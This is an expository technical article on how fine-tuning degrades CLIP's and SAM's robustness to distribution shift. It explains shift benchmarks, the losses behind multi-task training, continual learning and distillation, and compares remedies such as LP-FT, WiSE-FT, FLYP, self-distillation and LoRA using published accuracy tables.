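# Multi-task training, continual learning and distillation as defences of SAM and CLIP against distribution shift

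## Distribution shift, SAM, CLIP and the three techniques

Distribution shift is a difference between the images a computer-vision model was trained on and the images it is used on. A classifier trained on daylight photographs may fail on sketches, foggy scenes or microscope slides. The problem persists in foundation models, the large models that developers pretrain once on broad data and then reuse for many tasks. Two of the best known in vision are CLIP, released by OpenAI in 2021, which matches images with text, and the Segment Anything Model (SAM), released by Meta in 2023, which outlines objects. Both handle many kinds of image without extra training but lose accuracy when the images differ enough from their training data. Further training on one narrow dataset (fine-tuning) often makes them worse on images outside it.

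Researchers have tried to prevent or repair this loss with three kinds of training. Multi-task training gives one model several objectives at once. Continual learning trains a model on tasks, data or teachers that arrive one after another, while limiting forgetting, the loss of earlier skills. Distillation trains a student model to reproduce what a teacher model computes. The methods are easy to combine, and SAM-CLIP, which merges the two models into one, uses all three. How well they protect against shift depends a good deal on the kind of shift and on what counts as a loss.

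### How CLIP names an image and SAM outlines an object

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP's image encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. A second network, the text encoder, turns a caption into an embedding of the same length. For each batch of N pairs, training computes the cosine similarity between every image embedding and every text embedding, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Minimising the loss raises the similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. Each batch contained 32,768 pairs, so the model had to distinguish each image's caption from 32,767 others.

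This procedure does not fix a list of classes, so the user can supply one afterwards. Suppose the input is a photograph of a crane in a marsh, and the candidate classes are a crane (the bird), a heron and a construction crane. CLIP embeds the photograph and one short text per class, then compares the photograph with each text. In this invented example, the similarities are 0.30, 0.26 and 0.21. CLIP multiplies them by a learned factor (100 at most) and converts the results into probabilities with the softmax function. With a factor of 100, this gives about 98% for the bird, 2% for the heron and almost nothing for the machine. The output is the label with the highest probability. ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, contains both kinds of crane, and the word "crane" alone does not distinguish them. Wording also affects overall accuracy. Using "A photo of a {label}."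 instead of the label alone added 1.3 points on ImageNet, and averaging over 80 such templates added another 3.5. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% on ImageNet without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images. This is called zero-shot accuracy because the model had no specific training for the task.

CLIP can name an object only if its image and text encoders place the object's image and name close together in their shared embedding space. Training that changes the image embeddings but not the text embeddings can disrupt this alignment, even for classes absent from the new data.

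SAM has a different task, which is to locate an object in an image. *Segment Anything* (Mintun, Ravi and colleagues, 2023) builds it from three parts. A large image encoder processes the image once, a prompt encoder turns the user's point, box or rough mask into embeddings, and a small mask decoder combines the two to mark which pixels belong to the object. A prompt can be ambiguous. A click on a person's shirt could mean the shirt or the whole person, and a network with a single output would tend to average the two into a mask that fits neither. SAM therefore returns three masks, typically for a whole, a part and a subpart, each with a confidence score. The score is SAM's estimate of the mask's intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the predicted and true masks divided by the total area they cover. Researchers also usually evaluate such models by their mean IoU (mIoU)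 against true masks.

SAM outlines objects without naming them, while CLIP labels images without outlining the objects in them. Meta trained SAM on 11 million images with more than a billion masks, which SAM itself helped to produce. The survey *Prompt Engineering in Segment Anything Model* (2025) reports that many SAM variants build on the original method of processing prompts. SAM 3 also accepts text prompts.

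### Kinds of shift and their test sets

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Advances in Multimodal Adaptation and Generalization*, give the usual formal definition. A shift exists when the joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y differs between the source of the training data and the target:

$$P^{\text{target}}_{XY} \neq P^{\text{source}}_{XY}$$

This definition covers almost any difference because it doesn't specify size or direction, so in practice researchers define shift by a handful of test sets. Most of these keep ImageNet's classes but change the images.

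The mildest is ImageNet-V2. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected 10,000 new photographs by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could, including the website and upload period. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 points, and the best model dropped from 83% to 72%. The ranking of the models barely changed, which is evidence against the idea that years of tuning had overfitted them to the old test set. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop to slightly harder images, because keeping only the easiest candidate images restored the old scores almost exactly. How much of the drop counts as distribution shift is open to dispute. A later re-analysis put it at only 3.6 points after correcting for biases in how the new set was built, and *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) counts ImageNet-V2 as in-distribution.

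A change of style is much harsher. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, toys, tattoos and embroideries. ResNet-50, a standard classifier, made errors on 7.9% of ordinary photographs of those classes and on 63.9% of the renditions. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, which has 50 black-and-white sketches for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. AlexNet, an older network, classified 12% of them correctly. ImageNet-R includes line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, so gains on both are not fully independent evidence. *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2018) introduced DomainNet, which has about 0.6 million images,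 345 classes of its own and six styles: clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings from an online game, photographs and sketches. Each style has many images per class, so researchers can train a model on some styles and test it on another, or present the styles to it one after another.

ImageNet-A is a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. To build it, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded many pictures, removed those that ResNet-50 classified correctly, and picked clear images by hand from the rest. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, 8,925 remained after the ResNet-50 filter and 80 were kept in the end. The researchers estimate human accuracy at about 90%. DenseNet-121, which was not used in the filtering, scored around 2%, so the images are hard for networks other than ResNet-50 too. They still reflect the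 weaknesses of networks of that period, however, and a high score on ImageNet-A is weak evidence of performance on hard images in general.

Corruption is the easiest shift to control, because a program produces it. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) built ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruptions (noise, blur, weather effects, and digital artefacts such as JPEG compression) to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. CLIP's drop in accuracy varies widely between corruptions. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured one CLIP model's zero-shot accuracy at 68.4% on clean ImageNet images, 67.3% after changes of contrast and 59.0% after glass blur, which imitates the view through frosted glass. The drop also depends on severity. In *SwordBench* (2026),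 Gaussian noise noticeably hurt CLIP's performance from level 3 and shot noise from level 4. The benchmark omits level 5 because the object is often no longer recognisable, so errors on those images would not show that a model is fragile.

Time changes images more slowly. Recht and colleagues chose new photographs from the same upload period as ImageNet's because cars and mobile phones had changed so much since then. *Wild-Time* (2022) combines seven datasets from different fields in which the data drift naturally over the years, and tests models on the periods that follow their training data. The ImageNet-R paper, however, includes a test on shop fronts from Google Street View in which location mattered more than year. The training images came from North America in 2019. Testing on images from 2017 or 2018 made little difference to the methods compared, whereas testing on images from France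 roughly doubled the error rate.

Moving a model to a new field changes the classes as well as the images. Radford and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP performed poorly on satellite images, tumours in lymph-node tissue and German traffic signs. They caution that a zero-shot test of tumour recognition may mean little, since almost no human could pass one without training either.

All of these differ from adversarial perturbations, which an attacker computes in order to fool one particular model. Hendrycks and Dietterich put the distinction into two formulas. For a classifier f, a set C of corruptions c, and images x with labels y from the distribution D, corruption robustness is an average:

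$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\right]$$

Adversarial robustness is a minimum, over every change δ smaller than a budget b:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b} P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big)$$

An adversarial attack, unlike fog, is tailored to a particular network, and may need to alter each pixel by no more than 4 steps on a scale of 255. Despite its name, ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that were selected adversarially. Protection against adversarial attacks does not reliably extend to other shifts. Training against adversarial perturbations raised ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 68.6%, and its error on ordinary photographs from 7.9% to 25.1%. However, Hendrycks and Dietterich found one adversarial defence that made predictions steadier under everyday perturbations.

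The evidence is against treating robustness as a single quantity, so good results on one test set support claims only about that test set and closely related ones. None of the methods compared in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks et al.) helped consistently across the shifts it tested. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) compared 84 zero-shot CLIP models with 127 models trained without paired text. Relative to their overall accuracy, the CLIP models did better on six of ten visual factors, including texture and colour, and worse on unusual poses and partly visible objects. The pretraining data also mattered. CLIP models trained on the public LAION collection handled odd shapes better, while those trained on OpenAI's own data handled odd poses and backgrounds better.

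### The losses behind the three techniques

Training a network means adjusting its parameters θ to reduce a loss, a number that measures its errors. Each technique in effect adds a term to this loss.

Multi-task training adds up the losses of several tasks, with a weight w for each:

$$L(\theta)=\sum_t w_t\,L_t(\theta)$$

The loss weights determine which task's errors count for more when the tasks favour different parameter changes. Such sums of losses are common. SAM's training adds two losses, both computed on the same mask. Peng and colleagues add one classification loss per image style, plus a weighted term that makes the styles' features more similar.

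Multi-task training might help under distribution shift by making a model rely less on shortcuts. Wang and colleagues give the example of telling a sea turtle from a tortoise. Photographers find sea turtles in the sea and tortoises on land, so a classifier can do well by recognising water. If the model must also outline the animal, features of the animal itself become useful. But the background still predicts the animal's name, and nothing in the summed loss removes the incentive to use it. If every training image is a photograph, mistakes on sketches don't add to the loss.

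Continual learning starts from a model that already has a skill and tries to add another. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, explain why this is hard. If the data for tasks A and B are both at hand, one can mix them, and training finds parameters that suit both. If B arrives when A's data have gone, training on B moves whatever parameters it likes, including those that A depends on. Their remedy is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which attaches a spring to every parameter:

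$$L(\theta)=L_B(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j F_j\,(\theta_j-a_j)^2$$

Here L_B is the loss on task B, a_j is the value of parameter j after task A, and λ sets the weight of the old task relative to the new one. F_j, the stiffness of each spring, is an entry of the Fisher information matrix. To estimate it, one runs examples of task A through the network, measures how strongly the log-probability of the label changes when parameter j changes slightly, squares the result and averages over the examples. If one parameter has F = 10 and another has F = 0.1, moving each 0.2 away from its value after task A (with λ = 1) adds 0.2 to the loss for the first and 0.002 for the second, so training on B mostly changes parameters that have little effect on task A.

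The formula is derived from Bayes' rule, under which all the information task A provides about the parameters is contained in their probability distribution given A's data. That distribution is intractable, so EWC approximates it with a bell curve centred on the values a_j, whose width in each direction depends on F. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on handwritten digits, with a different fixed scrambling of the pixels for each task. With plain training, the network forgot the old tasks. Penalising changes to all parameters equally protected the first task but left too little freedom to learn the second. With EWC, the network retained the first task and learned the second. The method still appears in recent work, such as *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026), which sets out the same estimate of F for a medical model. *Towards continual task learning in artificial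 neural networks* (2021) points out that the original derivation covers only two tasks, and that critics doubt whether it extends to more.

Replay is a cruder remedy that mixes some of the old data into the new training, so the loss becomes the new task's loss plus a weighted loss on the old examples. Kirkpatrick and colleagues object that the stored data has to grow with the number of tasks. The more immediate obstacle for CLIP is that OpenAI published the model's weights and code but not its 400 million training pairs, so anyone who wants to replay them, or compute F on them, needs a substitute. Meta did release SAM's training images and masks.

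Self-distillation needs no old data. It keeps a frozen copy of the model from before the new training and penalises the distance d between the copy's output and the current model's output on whatever images are available:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\lambda\,d\big(f_{\text{old}}(x),f_\theta(x)\big)$$

Liu and colleagues use a loss of this kind for CLIP, though not under that name. One term pulls the embedding of a corrupted image towards that of its clean version, and another, weighted by λ, keeps the new model's embedding of the clean image close to the original model's. With λ = 0, the model becomes steadier under corruption but less accurate on clean images. Raising λ to 5 preserves accuracy on clean images but loses much of the gain in steadiness.

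Penalties on weight changes, replay and distillation from a frozen copy of the original model can all help under distribution shift because they keep the new model close to the original. CLIP already handles many sketches and paintings, so a model that stays close to CLIP should handle them too. Staying close also preserves the original's failures, so any robustness beyond the original's has to come from the new data.

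Distillation in general takes the teacher from anywhere. If teacher and student both output probabilities over classes, p_T and p_S, the usual loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_T\,\|\,p_S)=\sum_k p_T(k)\,\log\frac{p_T(k)}{p_S(k)}$$

Suppose the teacher gives a picture 0.7 for wolf, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for fox, and the student gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The divergence is about 0.085, and it reaches zero only when the two agree exactly. The student thus learns that this wolf looks somewhat like a dog, which a bare label would never tell it. The formula does not strictly require a teacher. Dong and colleagues describe a system in which a network for camera images and a network for 3D scans learn to imitate each other's predictions through the same divergence. When the outputs are embeddings, as with CLIP, researchers often match directions instead, with the cosine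 distance:

$$1-\cos\big(f_T(x),f_S(x)\big)$$

In distillation, a robust teacher can pass on its robustness to a student, and it can label sketches or blurred pictures for which no human labels exist. But the loss compares the two models only on the training images, so a student trained on photographs can match its teacher perfectly on them and still differ from it on sketches. A student that closely matches its teacher also inherits its faults, so if a CLIP teacher has trouble recognising half-hidden objects, the student will too.

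No technique on this list can guarantee more, because learning for a new distribution is impossible without some assumption about how it relates to the old one, as Wang and colleagues note, citing earlier theoretical work. Multi-task training assumes that the tasks favour features that remain useful after the shift. Continual learning assumes that the original model was already good on the shifted images, and distillation assumes that the student's agreement with the teacher on the training images extends to the shifted ones. Any of these assumptions may hold in a particular case, but only a test on the shifted images can show whether it does.

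### Retention, robustness and the share of loss recovered

Papers on these methods often report retention and robustness as if they were the same thing. Retention means that a model still does well on an old test after new training, so measuring it requires running that test before and after the training. Robustness means that a model's accuracy holds when the inputs change, so measuring it requires testing the same model on two sets of images.

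A hypothetical model correctly names 80% of animal photographs and 65% of animal sketches, and is then trained on satellite images. If it now scores 79% on the photographs and 45% on the sketches, it has kept its main skill but lost much of its robustness. If it scores 66% and 63%, the gap between photographs and sketches has almost closed, but only because its accuracy on photographs fell so far. A paper would miss these losses if it reported only photograph accuracy in the first case or only the gap in the second.

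Forgetting and loss of robustness can also coincide. CLIP recognises paintings before any fine-tuning, so a later fall in accuracy on ImageNet-R is both. Even fitting a new classifier to CLIP's unchanged features, which raised ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points, lowered ImageNet-R accuracy by 4.7 points. Methods against forgetting have a real chance of preventing such losses, but retaining old skills does not help with shifted images that the original model never handled well.

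Robustness can mean a model's accuracy on shifted images, or only the part of that accuracy that its performance on ordinary images does not explain, which researchers call effective robustness. Better classifiers tend to do better on shifted images too, so some of any gain is expected. For ImageNet-V2, Recht and colleagues fitted a line in which accuracy is about 1.11 times the accuracy on ImageNet, minus 20.2 points. A model with 80% on ImageNet should therefore get 68.6% on ImageNet-V2, and if it gets 72%, it has 3.4 points of effective robustness.

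To compare methods across papers, it helps to ask how much of the damage each one undoes:

$$\text{share of loss recovered}=\frac{\text{method}-\text{naive training}}{\text{reference}-\text{naive training}}$$

The reference is the score we want to keep, often that of the original model. Naive training is the same new training without any protection. If the reference is 80, naive training lowers the score to 60, and the method under study reaches 75, then the method recovers 15 of the 20 points lost, a share of 75%. A method that reached only 55 would have a share of −25%, because it would score 5 points below naive training.

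All three scores must come from the same test under the same conditions. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet is 76.2% in Radford and colleagues' paper and 68.4% in Liu and colleagues'. The two teams ran slightly different versions of the model, but the choice of prompts alone can also change the score by almost five points. Taking the reference score from one paper and the method's score from the other would add or remove almost eight points of apparent loss.

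The measure fails when naive training causes no loss. If the reference and naive training both score 80, the formula divides by zero. If the reference is still 80 but naive training scores 82 and the method 84, the formula gives −100%, although the method has the best score of the three. The measure is also unreliable when the loss is small. On a test of 10,000 images, the size of ImageNet-V2, each accuracy is uncertain by about one point either way, so a share computed from a two-point loss is mostly noise.

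A weak reference causes a subtler problem because the result looks excellent. Suppose the original model scores 52 on tumour images with two possible answers, where guessing gives 50. Naive training on photographs lowers the score to 48, and a protective method brings it back to 52. The method has recovered 100% of the loss, but the model is still useless for tumours.

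## What fine-tuning on ImageNet costs CLIP, and how much is regained

Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet makes it more accurate on ImageNet photographs and less accurate on many other pictures. In *The Geometry of Robustness*, Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026) measured both effects on ViT-B/16, a mid-sized CLIP model. Their paper introduces a method called GRACE, but one of its tables also compares the original CLIP with ordinary fine-tuning and two older remedies, WiSE-FT and FLYP. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

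| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 68.35 | 61.9 | 48.3 | 77.6 | 50.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3 | 70.6 | 45.1 | 65.6 | 36.6 |
| WiSE-FT | 82.5 | 73.1 | 51.6 | 75.1 | 47.6 |
| FLYP | 82.6 | 73.0 | 49.6 | 71.4 | 48.1 |

Ordinary fine-tuning raises CLIP's score on ImageNet by 13 points, but lowers it by 12.0 points on the paintings, toys and tattoos of ImageNet-R and by 13.5 on the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A. WiSE-FT, which averages the weights from before and after fine-tuning, regains 9.5 points (79% of the loss) on ImageNet-R and 11.0 points (81%) on ImageNet-A. FLYP, which fine-tunes with CLIP's own pretraining loss, regains 48% and 85%. The half-point difference between the two methods on ImageNet-A could be sampling noise, since each score on its 7,500 images is uncertain by about one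 point. WiSE-FT's lead of 3.7 points on the 30,000 images of ImageNet-R is too large to be noise.

Fine-tuning raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-V2 from 61.9% to 70.6%, so there was no lost accuracy to regain, but it removed nearly all of CLIP's effective robustness there, which is its accuracy beyond what its ImageNet accuracy predicts. On the line that Recht and colleagues fitted, a model with CLIP's ImageNet accuracy should get 55.7% on ImageNet-V2, and CLIP exceeded that by 6.2 points before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model exceeds its own expected score by only 0.6 points, and WiSE-FT exceeds its own by 1.7.

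Fine-tuning lowered CLIP's accuracy on sketches by 3.2 points, but WiSE-FT finished 3.3 points above the original CLIP. Undoing the damage would only have restored the original accuracy, so fine-tuning must also have taught the model something about the 1,000 classes that helps with drawings. This benefit shows once the damage is small enough.

These shares do not hold for other versions of CLIP. On ViT-B/32, which uses coarser patches, WiSE-FT regains 37% of the loss on ImageNet-R and 99% on ImageNet-A, while FLYP regains 44% and 74%, based on Chopra and colleagues' scores. This reverses the ranking of the two methods on both tests.

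### How fine-tuning distorts features

An image classifier has an encoder that computes features and a head that turns them into class scores. Full fine-tuning trains both, while linear probing freezes the encoder and trains only the head. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared the two methods on ten shifted test sets, using CLIP and other pretrained models. Full fine-tuning had a higher average accuracy than linear probing on images like the training images (85.1% against 82.9%), but a lower one on the shifted images (59.3% against 66.2%).

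Their explanation starts from the gradient, the quantity that tells training how to change each weight. Take a model with a single feature, a weighted sum b·x of the inputs, and a head that multiplies it by v. For an example x with correct output y, the gradient of the squared error with respect to b is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial b}\,(v\,b^\top x-y)^2 = 2\,(v\,b^\top x-y)\,v\,x$$

This is a multiple of x, so training changes the feature only along directions in which the training inputs vary.

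A small invented example shows the harm. The correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂, and the pretrained feature is x₁ + x₂, so the head only has to double it. In every training example, x₂ is zero. Linear probing, which trains only the head, learns the factor 2, and the model is right on all inputs. Suppose instead that the head starts at 1 and training adjusts the head and feature together in small steps. The head and the weight on x₁ both rise to 1.41, because 1.41 × 1.41 is about 2, while the weight on x₂ stays at 1. The model now computes 2x₁ + 1.41x₂, which is right on the training data but wrong whenever x₂ isn't zero. A new head can't fix this, because no multiple of 1.41x₁ + x₂ equals 2x₁ + 2x₂.

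Kumar and colleagues proved a general version of this result for two-layer linear networks. If the pretrained features are good enough and the shifted data vary in directions that the training data lack, the error on shifted data stays above a positive bound throughout fine-tuning, so stopping early does not help. In their experiments, too, fine-tuning had a lower average accuracy on shifted data than linear probing (61.3% against 67.1%), even when they used the shifted test sets to pick the stopping point.

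Real encoders are not linear, and the direct evidence for the mechanism is weaker. On an animal dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of ordinary test images by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The features of ordinary images moved more, as predicted, but only by 13%, whereas in the linear model some features do not move at all.

Fine-tuning makes CLIP's features themselves less useful for shifted images, so the drop in accuracy is not only due to a head poorly suited to those images. Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Protection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, tested this by saving CLIP at successive stages of fine-tuning and training a fresh head on the shifted images each time. The fresh heads became less accurate as fine-tuning went on, which would not have happened if the features had survived.

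### Training the head before the backbone

If the damage comes from features moving to make up for a bad head, the obvious remedy is to start with a good one. Kumar and colleagues do this with LP-FT (linear probing, then fine-tuning), which trains the head while the encoder is frozen, then unfreezes the encoder and trains both. In the invented case, the first step sets the head to 2, which brings the error to zero, so the second step changes nothing. In the animal experiment, LP-FT moved the features about 20 times less than ordinary fine-tuning did.

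LP-FT had the best averages of the three methods, 85.7% on ordinary images and 68.9% on shifted ones. For CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet, the published averages work out to about 60.6% across ImageNet-V2, R, A and Sketch with LP-FT, 48.1% with ordinary fine-tuning and 58.1% with training the head alone. The original CLIP averages 59.5% on the same four sets in Chopra and colleagues' table. LP-FT therefore seems to recover roughly all the accuracy that ordinary fine-tuning loses, although this comparison combines results from two papers and its average includes ImageNet-V2, where fine-tuning helps.

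CLIP, however, already has a good head in the text embeddings of the class names. Kumar and colleagues started ordinary fine-tuning from a random head and reached 52.4% on ImageNet-R. Chopra and colleagues built the head from text embeddings, and their fine-tuned model reached 65.6%. Their settings also differed in other ways, but the gap fits the theory. A good starting head is still not enough to prevent the loss of accuracy, since the 12-point loss in the opening table occurred despite one.

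### Averaging the old and new weights

WiSE-FT comes from Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*. It leaves fine-tuning alone and corrects the result. One keeps the original weights θ₀, fine-tunes as usual to get θ₁, and then mixes the two, weight by weight:

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1$$

If a weight was 0.40 before fine-tuning and 0.60 after, α = 0.5 gives 0.50. The result is a single network of the usual size, so running it takes no extra compute. Trying another α requires no new training.

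Averaging the weights works, which is surprising because the average of two networks trained from different random weights usually does no better than guessing. Fine-tuning starts from the original model, and Wortsman and colleagues found that accuracy stays high all along the straight line between the original and fine-tuned weights, though they leave open why.

Weight averaging is easier to understand when fine-tuning changes only the head, because it is then the same as averaging the two models' class scores. The gap between the top two scores was larger for the original CLIP than for the fine-tuned model on most of the shifted test sets, but smaller on ImageNet. The average therefore tends to agree with the original model on unusual images and with the fine-tuned one on ordinary photographs, without any rule for distinguishing the two kinds of image.

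With a larger CLIP, ViT-L/14 at a resolution of 336 pixels, averaging with α = 0.5 recovered more accuracy than fine-tuning had lost. On ImageNet-R, fine-tuning lowered accuracy from 89.0% to 79.8%, and averaging raised it to 89.4%, recovering 104% of the loss. On ImageNet-A, fine-tuning lowered accuracy from 77.7% to 65.4%, and averaging raised it to 79.9%, recovering 118%. Averaging also raised ImageNet accuracy from 86.2% after fine-tuning to 86.8%.

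α affects accuracy more on shifted images than on ImageNet. When Tan and colleagues raised α from 0.4 to 0.6 and then 0.8 on ViT-B/16, ImageNet accuracy rose from 80.5% to 82.4% and 82.5%, while ImageNet-R accuracy fell from 79.6% to 77.2% and 72.7%. Choosing α by ImageNet accuracy alone would mean picking 0.8 over 0.6, which gains 0.1 points on ImageNet and loses 4.5 on ImageNet-R. Chopra and colleagues chose their settings on ImageNet validation images, and their 75.1% on ImageNet-R lies between Tan and colleagues' results for 0.6 and 0.8. The 79% share in the opening table is therefore probably not the most that WiSE-FT can recover.

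The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, similarly affects fine-tuning in a way that ImageNet accuracy barely shows. Wortsman and colleagues found two learning rates whose results differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points under shift. The share of lost accuracy that a method recovers therefore depends on how carefully researchers ran the ordinary fine-tuning used as its baseline.

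Averaging with the original model also depends on the original being useful for the task. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, tested it on iWildCam, a set of wildlife-camera photographs on which the original CLIP scored only 11.0 out of 100 under shift. Fine-tuning reached 35.6, but averaging with α = 0.5 lowered that to 30.8. Wortsman and colleagues had reported a gain of 6.2 points on the same dataset with their larger CLIP, so averaging can still help when the original is weak. The method also failed when researchers trained SAM to imitate CLIP, and averaging over many tasks in a row has other difficulties.

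### Keeping the contrastive loss

FLYP, short for "finetune like you pretrain", turns each label into a caption such as "a photo of a crane" and continues CLIP's pretraining on these image-caption pairs. Ordinary fine-tuning compares each image with a fixed list of classes and adjusts the image encoder and the head. FLYP updates both the image and text encoders, so the text embeddings can change along with the image embeddings.

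*Finetune like you pretrain* (2022) found that fine-tuning with the contrastive loss used in pretraining consistently outperformed methods designed specifically for fine-tuning image-text models, and left the reason as an open problem. The contrastive loss does not by itself prevent fine-tuning from reducing accuracy under distribution shift. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned BASIC-L, a larger relative of CLIP, with a contrastive loss. When they averaged the fine-tuned weights with the original ones, average accuracy on five shifted test sets rose by more than 7 points over the fine-tuned model.

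The share of lost accuracy that FLYP recovers on ImageNet-R depends on the fine-tuning baseline. FLYP scores 71.4% in both Chopra and colleagues' table and Morelli and colleagues', but ordinary fine-tuning scores 65.6% in the first and 71.3% in the second. FLYP therefore recovers 48% of the loss in the first table and 2% in the second. On ImageNet-A, it recovers most of the loss in both, at 85% and 73%.

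Training the text encoder on ImageNet may also reduce CLIP's accuracy on other classes, because the encoder may represent their names less accurately. On ViT-B/32, Chopra and colleagues found that CLIP's average accuracy on eight other datasets fell from 59.3% to 57.2% after ordinary fine-tuning and to 54.4% after FLYP. The largest drop with FLYP was on car models, from 51.5% to 33.7%. Morelli and colleagues, using ViT-B/16 and four other datasets, found that FLYP preserved more accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning. The original model scored 86.7%, compared with 85.0% after FLYP and 83.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. Chopra and colleagues' own ViT-B/16 results do not settle which method preserves more. They show ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet raising accuracy on satellite images from 54.7% to 68.5%, which is hard to believe because ImageNet consists of everyday photographs.

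### Penalties, self-distillation and LoRA

LP-FT, WiSE-FT and FLYP come from work on fine-tuning. In 2024, Tan and colleagues tested whether methods for preventing forgetting would do as well, comparing several on ViT-B/16. Two penalise changes from the original weights, using either the absolute size of each change (L1) or its square (L2). A third, self-distillation, penalises the squared distance between the fine-tuned model's outputs and the original CLIP's outputs on the same ImageNet photographs.

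The fourth is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a weight matrix W₀ and learns only a correction BA, where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A a short, wide one. For a 768 × 768 matrix, a rank-8 correction has 12,288 trainable parameters instead of 589,824.

The table gives each method's results at the setting with the best average over five shifted test sets: ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes. This choice makes every method look better than it would in practice, where nobody has the shifted test results in advance.

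| Method | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | Share of ImageNet-R loss recovered | Average of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 68.3 | 77.6 | – | 58.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.5 | 65.3 | – | 53.8 |
| L1 penalty | 79.9 | 77.2 | 97% | 61.6 |
| L2 penalty | 76.9 | 78.5 | 107% | 61.4 |
| Self-distillation | 82.5 | 78.5 | 107% | 62.2 |
| LoRA, rank 2 | 75.8 | 74.9 | 78% | 59.0 |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.4 | 80.5 | 79.6 | 116% | 63.5 |

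(WiSE-FT's scores on ImageNet-A, Sketch and ObjectNet seem to stand in the wrong columns of the original table, which does not affect the average.)

Tan and colleagues' figures support a narrower claim than their conclusion that WiSE-FT is the strongest method. WiSE-FT's best average on the shifted sets comes with ImageNet accuracy two points below self-distillation's. When WiSE-FT uses α = 0.6, the two methods are level on ImageNet, and self-distillation is slightly ahead on the shifted sets, at 62.2% against 61.9%. Self-distillation also did better in the team's second experiment, where fine-tuning on DomainNet's photographs lowered CLIP's average accuracy on the other five styles from 54.7% to 50.8%. Self-distillation raised that average to 55.2%, regaining 113% of the loss, while WiSE-FT, at nearly the same accuracy on photographs, raised it to 53.9%, regaining 80%.

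The L2 penalty also protects accuracy on shifted images, but it limits the gain on ImageNet more than self-distillation does. Its strongest setting kept ImageNet-R at 78.5% but let ImageNet accuracy rise only to 71.7%. Kirkpatrick and colleagues had the same problem with scrambled digits when they penalised changes to all parameters equally. Self-distillation lets the weights change freely as long as the student's outputs stay close to the teacher's. Matching these outputs only on photographs also protected accuracy on paintings and sketches, so the assumption behind distillation held in this case.

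Other evidence on continual-learning methods is less favourable. Wortsman and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Andreassen and colleagues that many of these methods gave no robustness to several natural shifts. They also tried a squared penalty on weight changes themselves, but it did not match WiSE-FT.

LoRA did worst in the table, and on DomainNet it scored slightly below ordinary fine-tuning. This may be partly because Tan and colleagues used the same learning rate for every method. In *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP*, Xia (2026) trained CLIP on pictures of pet breeds at four learning rates. LoRA's accuracy was only 19.1% at the lowest rate but 91.9% at the highest, slightly better than the best full fine-tuning result.

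LoRA also retained much more of CLIP's earlier ability than full fine-tuning did. The original model scored 60.2% on CIFAR-100, a set of images of everyday objects that was not used in fine-tuning. At the best settings for pets, the fully fine-tuned model scored 5.0% on CIFAR-100 and the LoRA model 51.9%, so LoRA avoided 85% of the loss. These scores measure only retention, and Xia did not test the models on altered pictures of pets.

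### Restricting which features may change

The newest of these methods, Morelli and colleagues' SAE-FT, is designed to control what changes in the embeddings as well as how much. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each CLIP embedding as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is a direction in the embedding space and often corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as "ladder" or "red paint". For ViT-B/16, the dictionary has 2,048 entries, with 16 active for each image.

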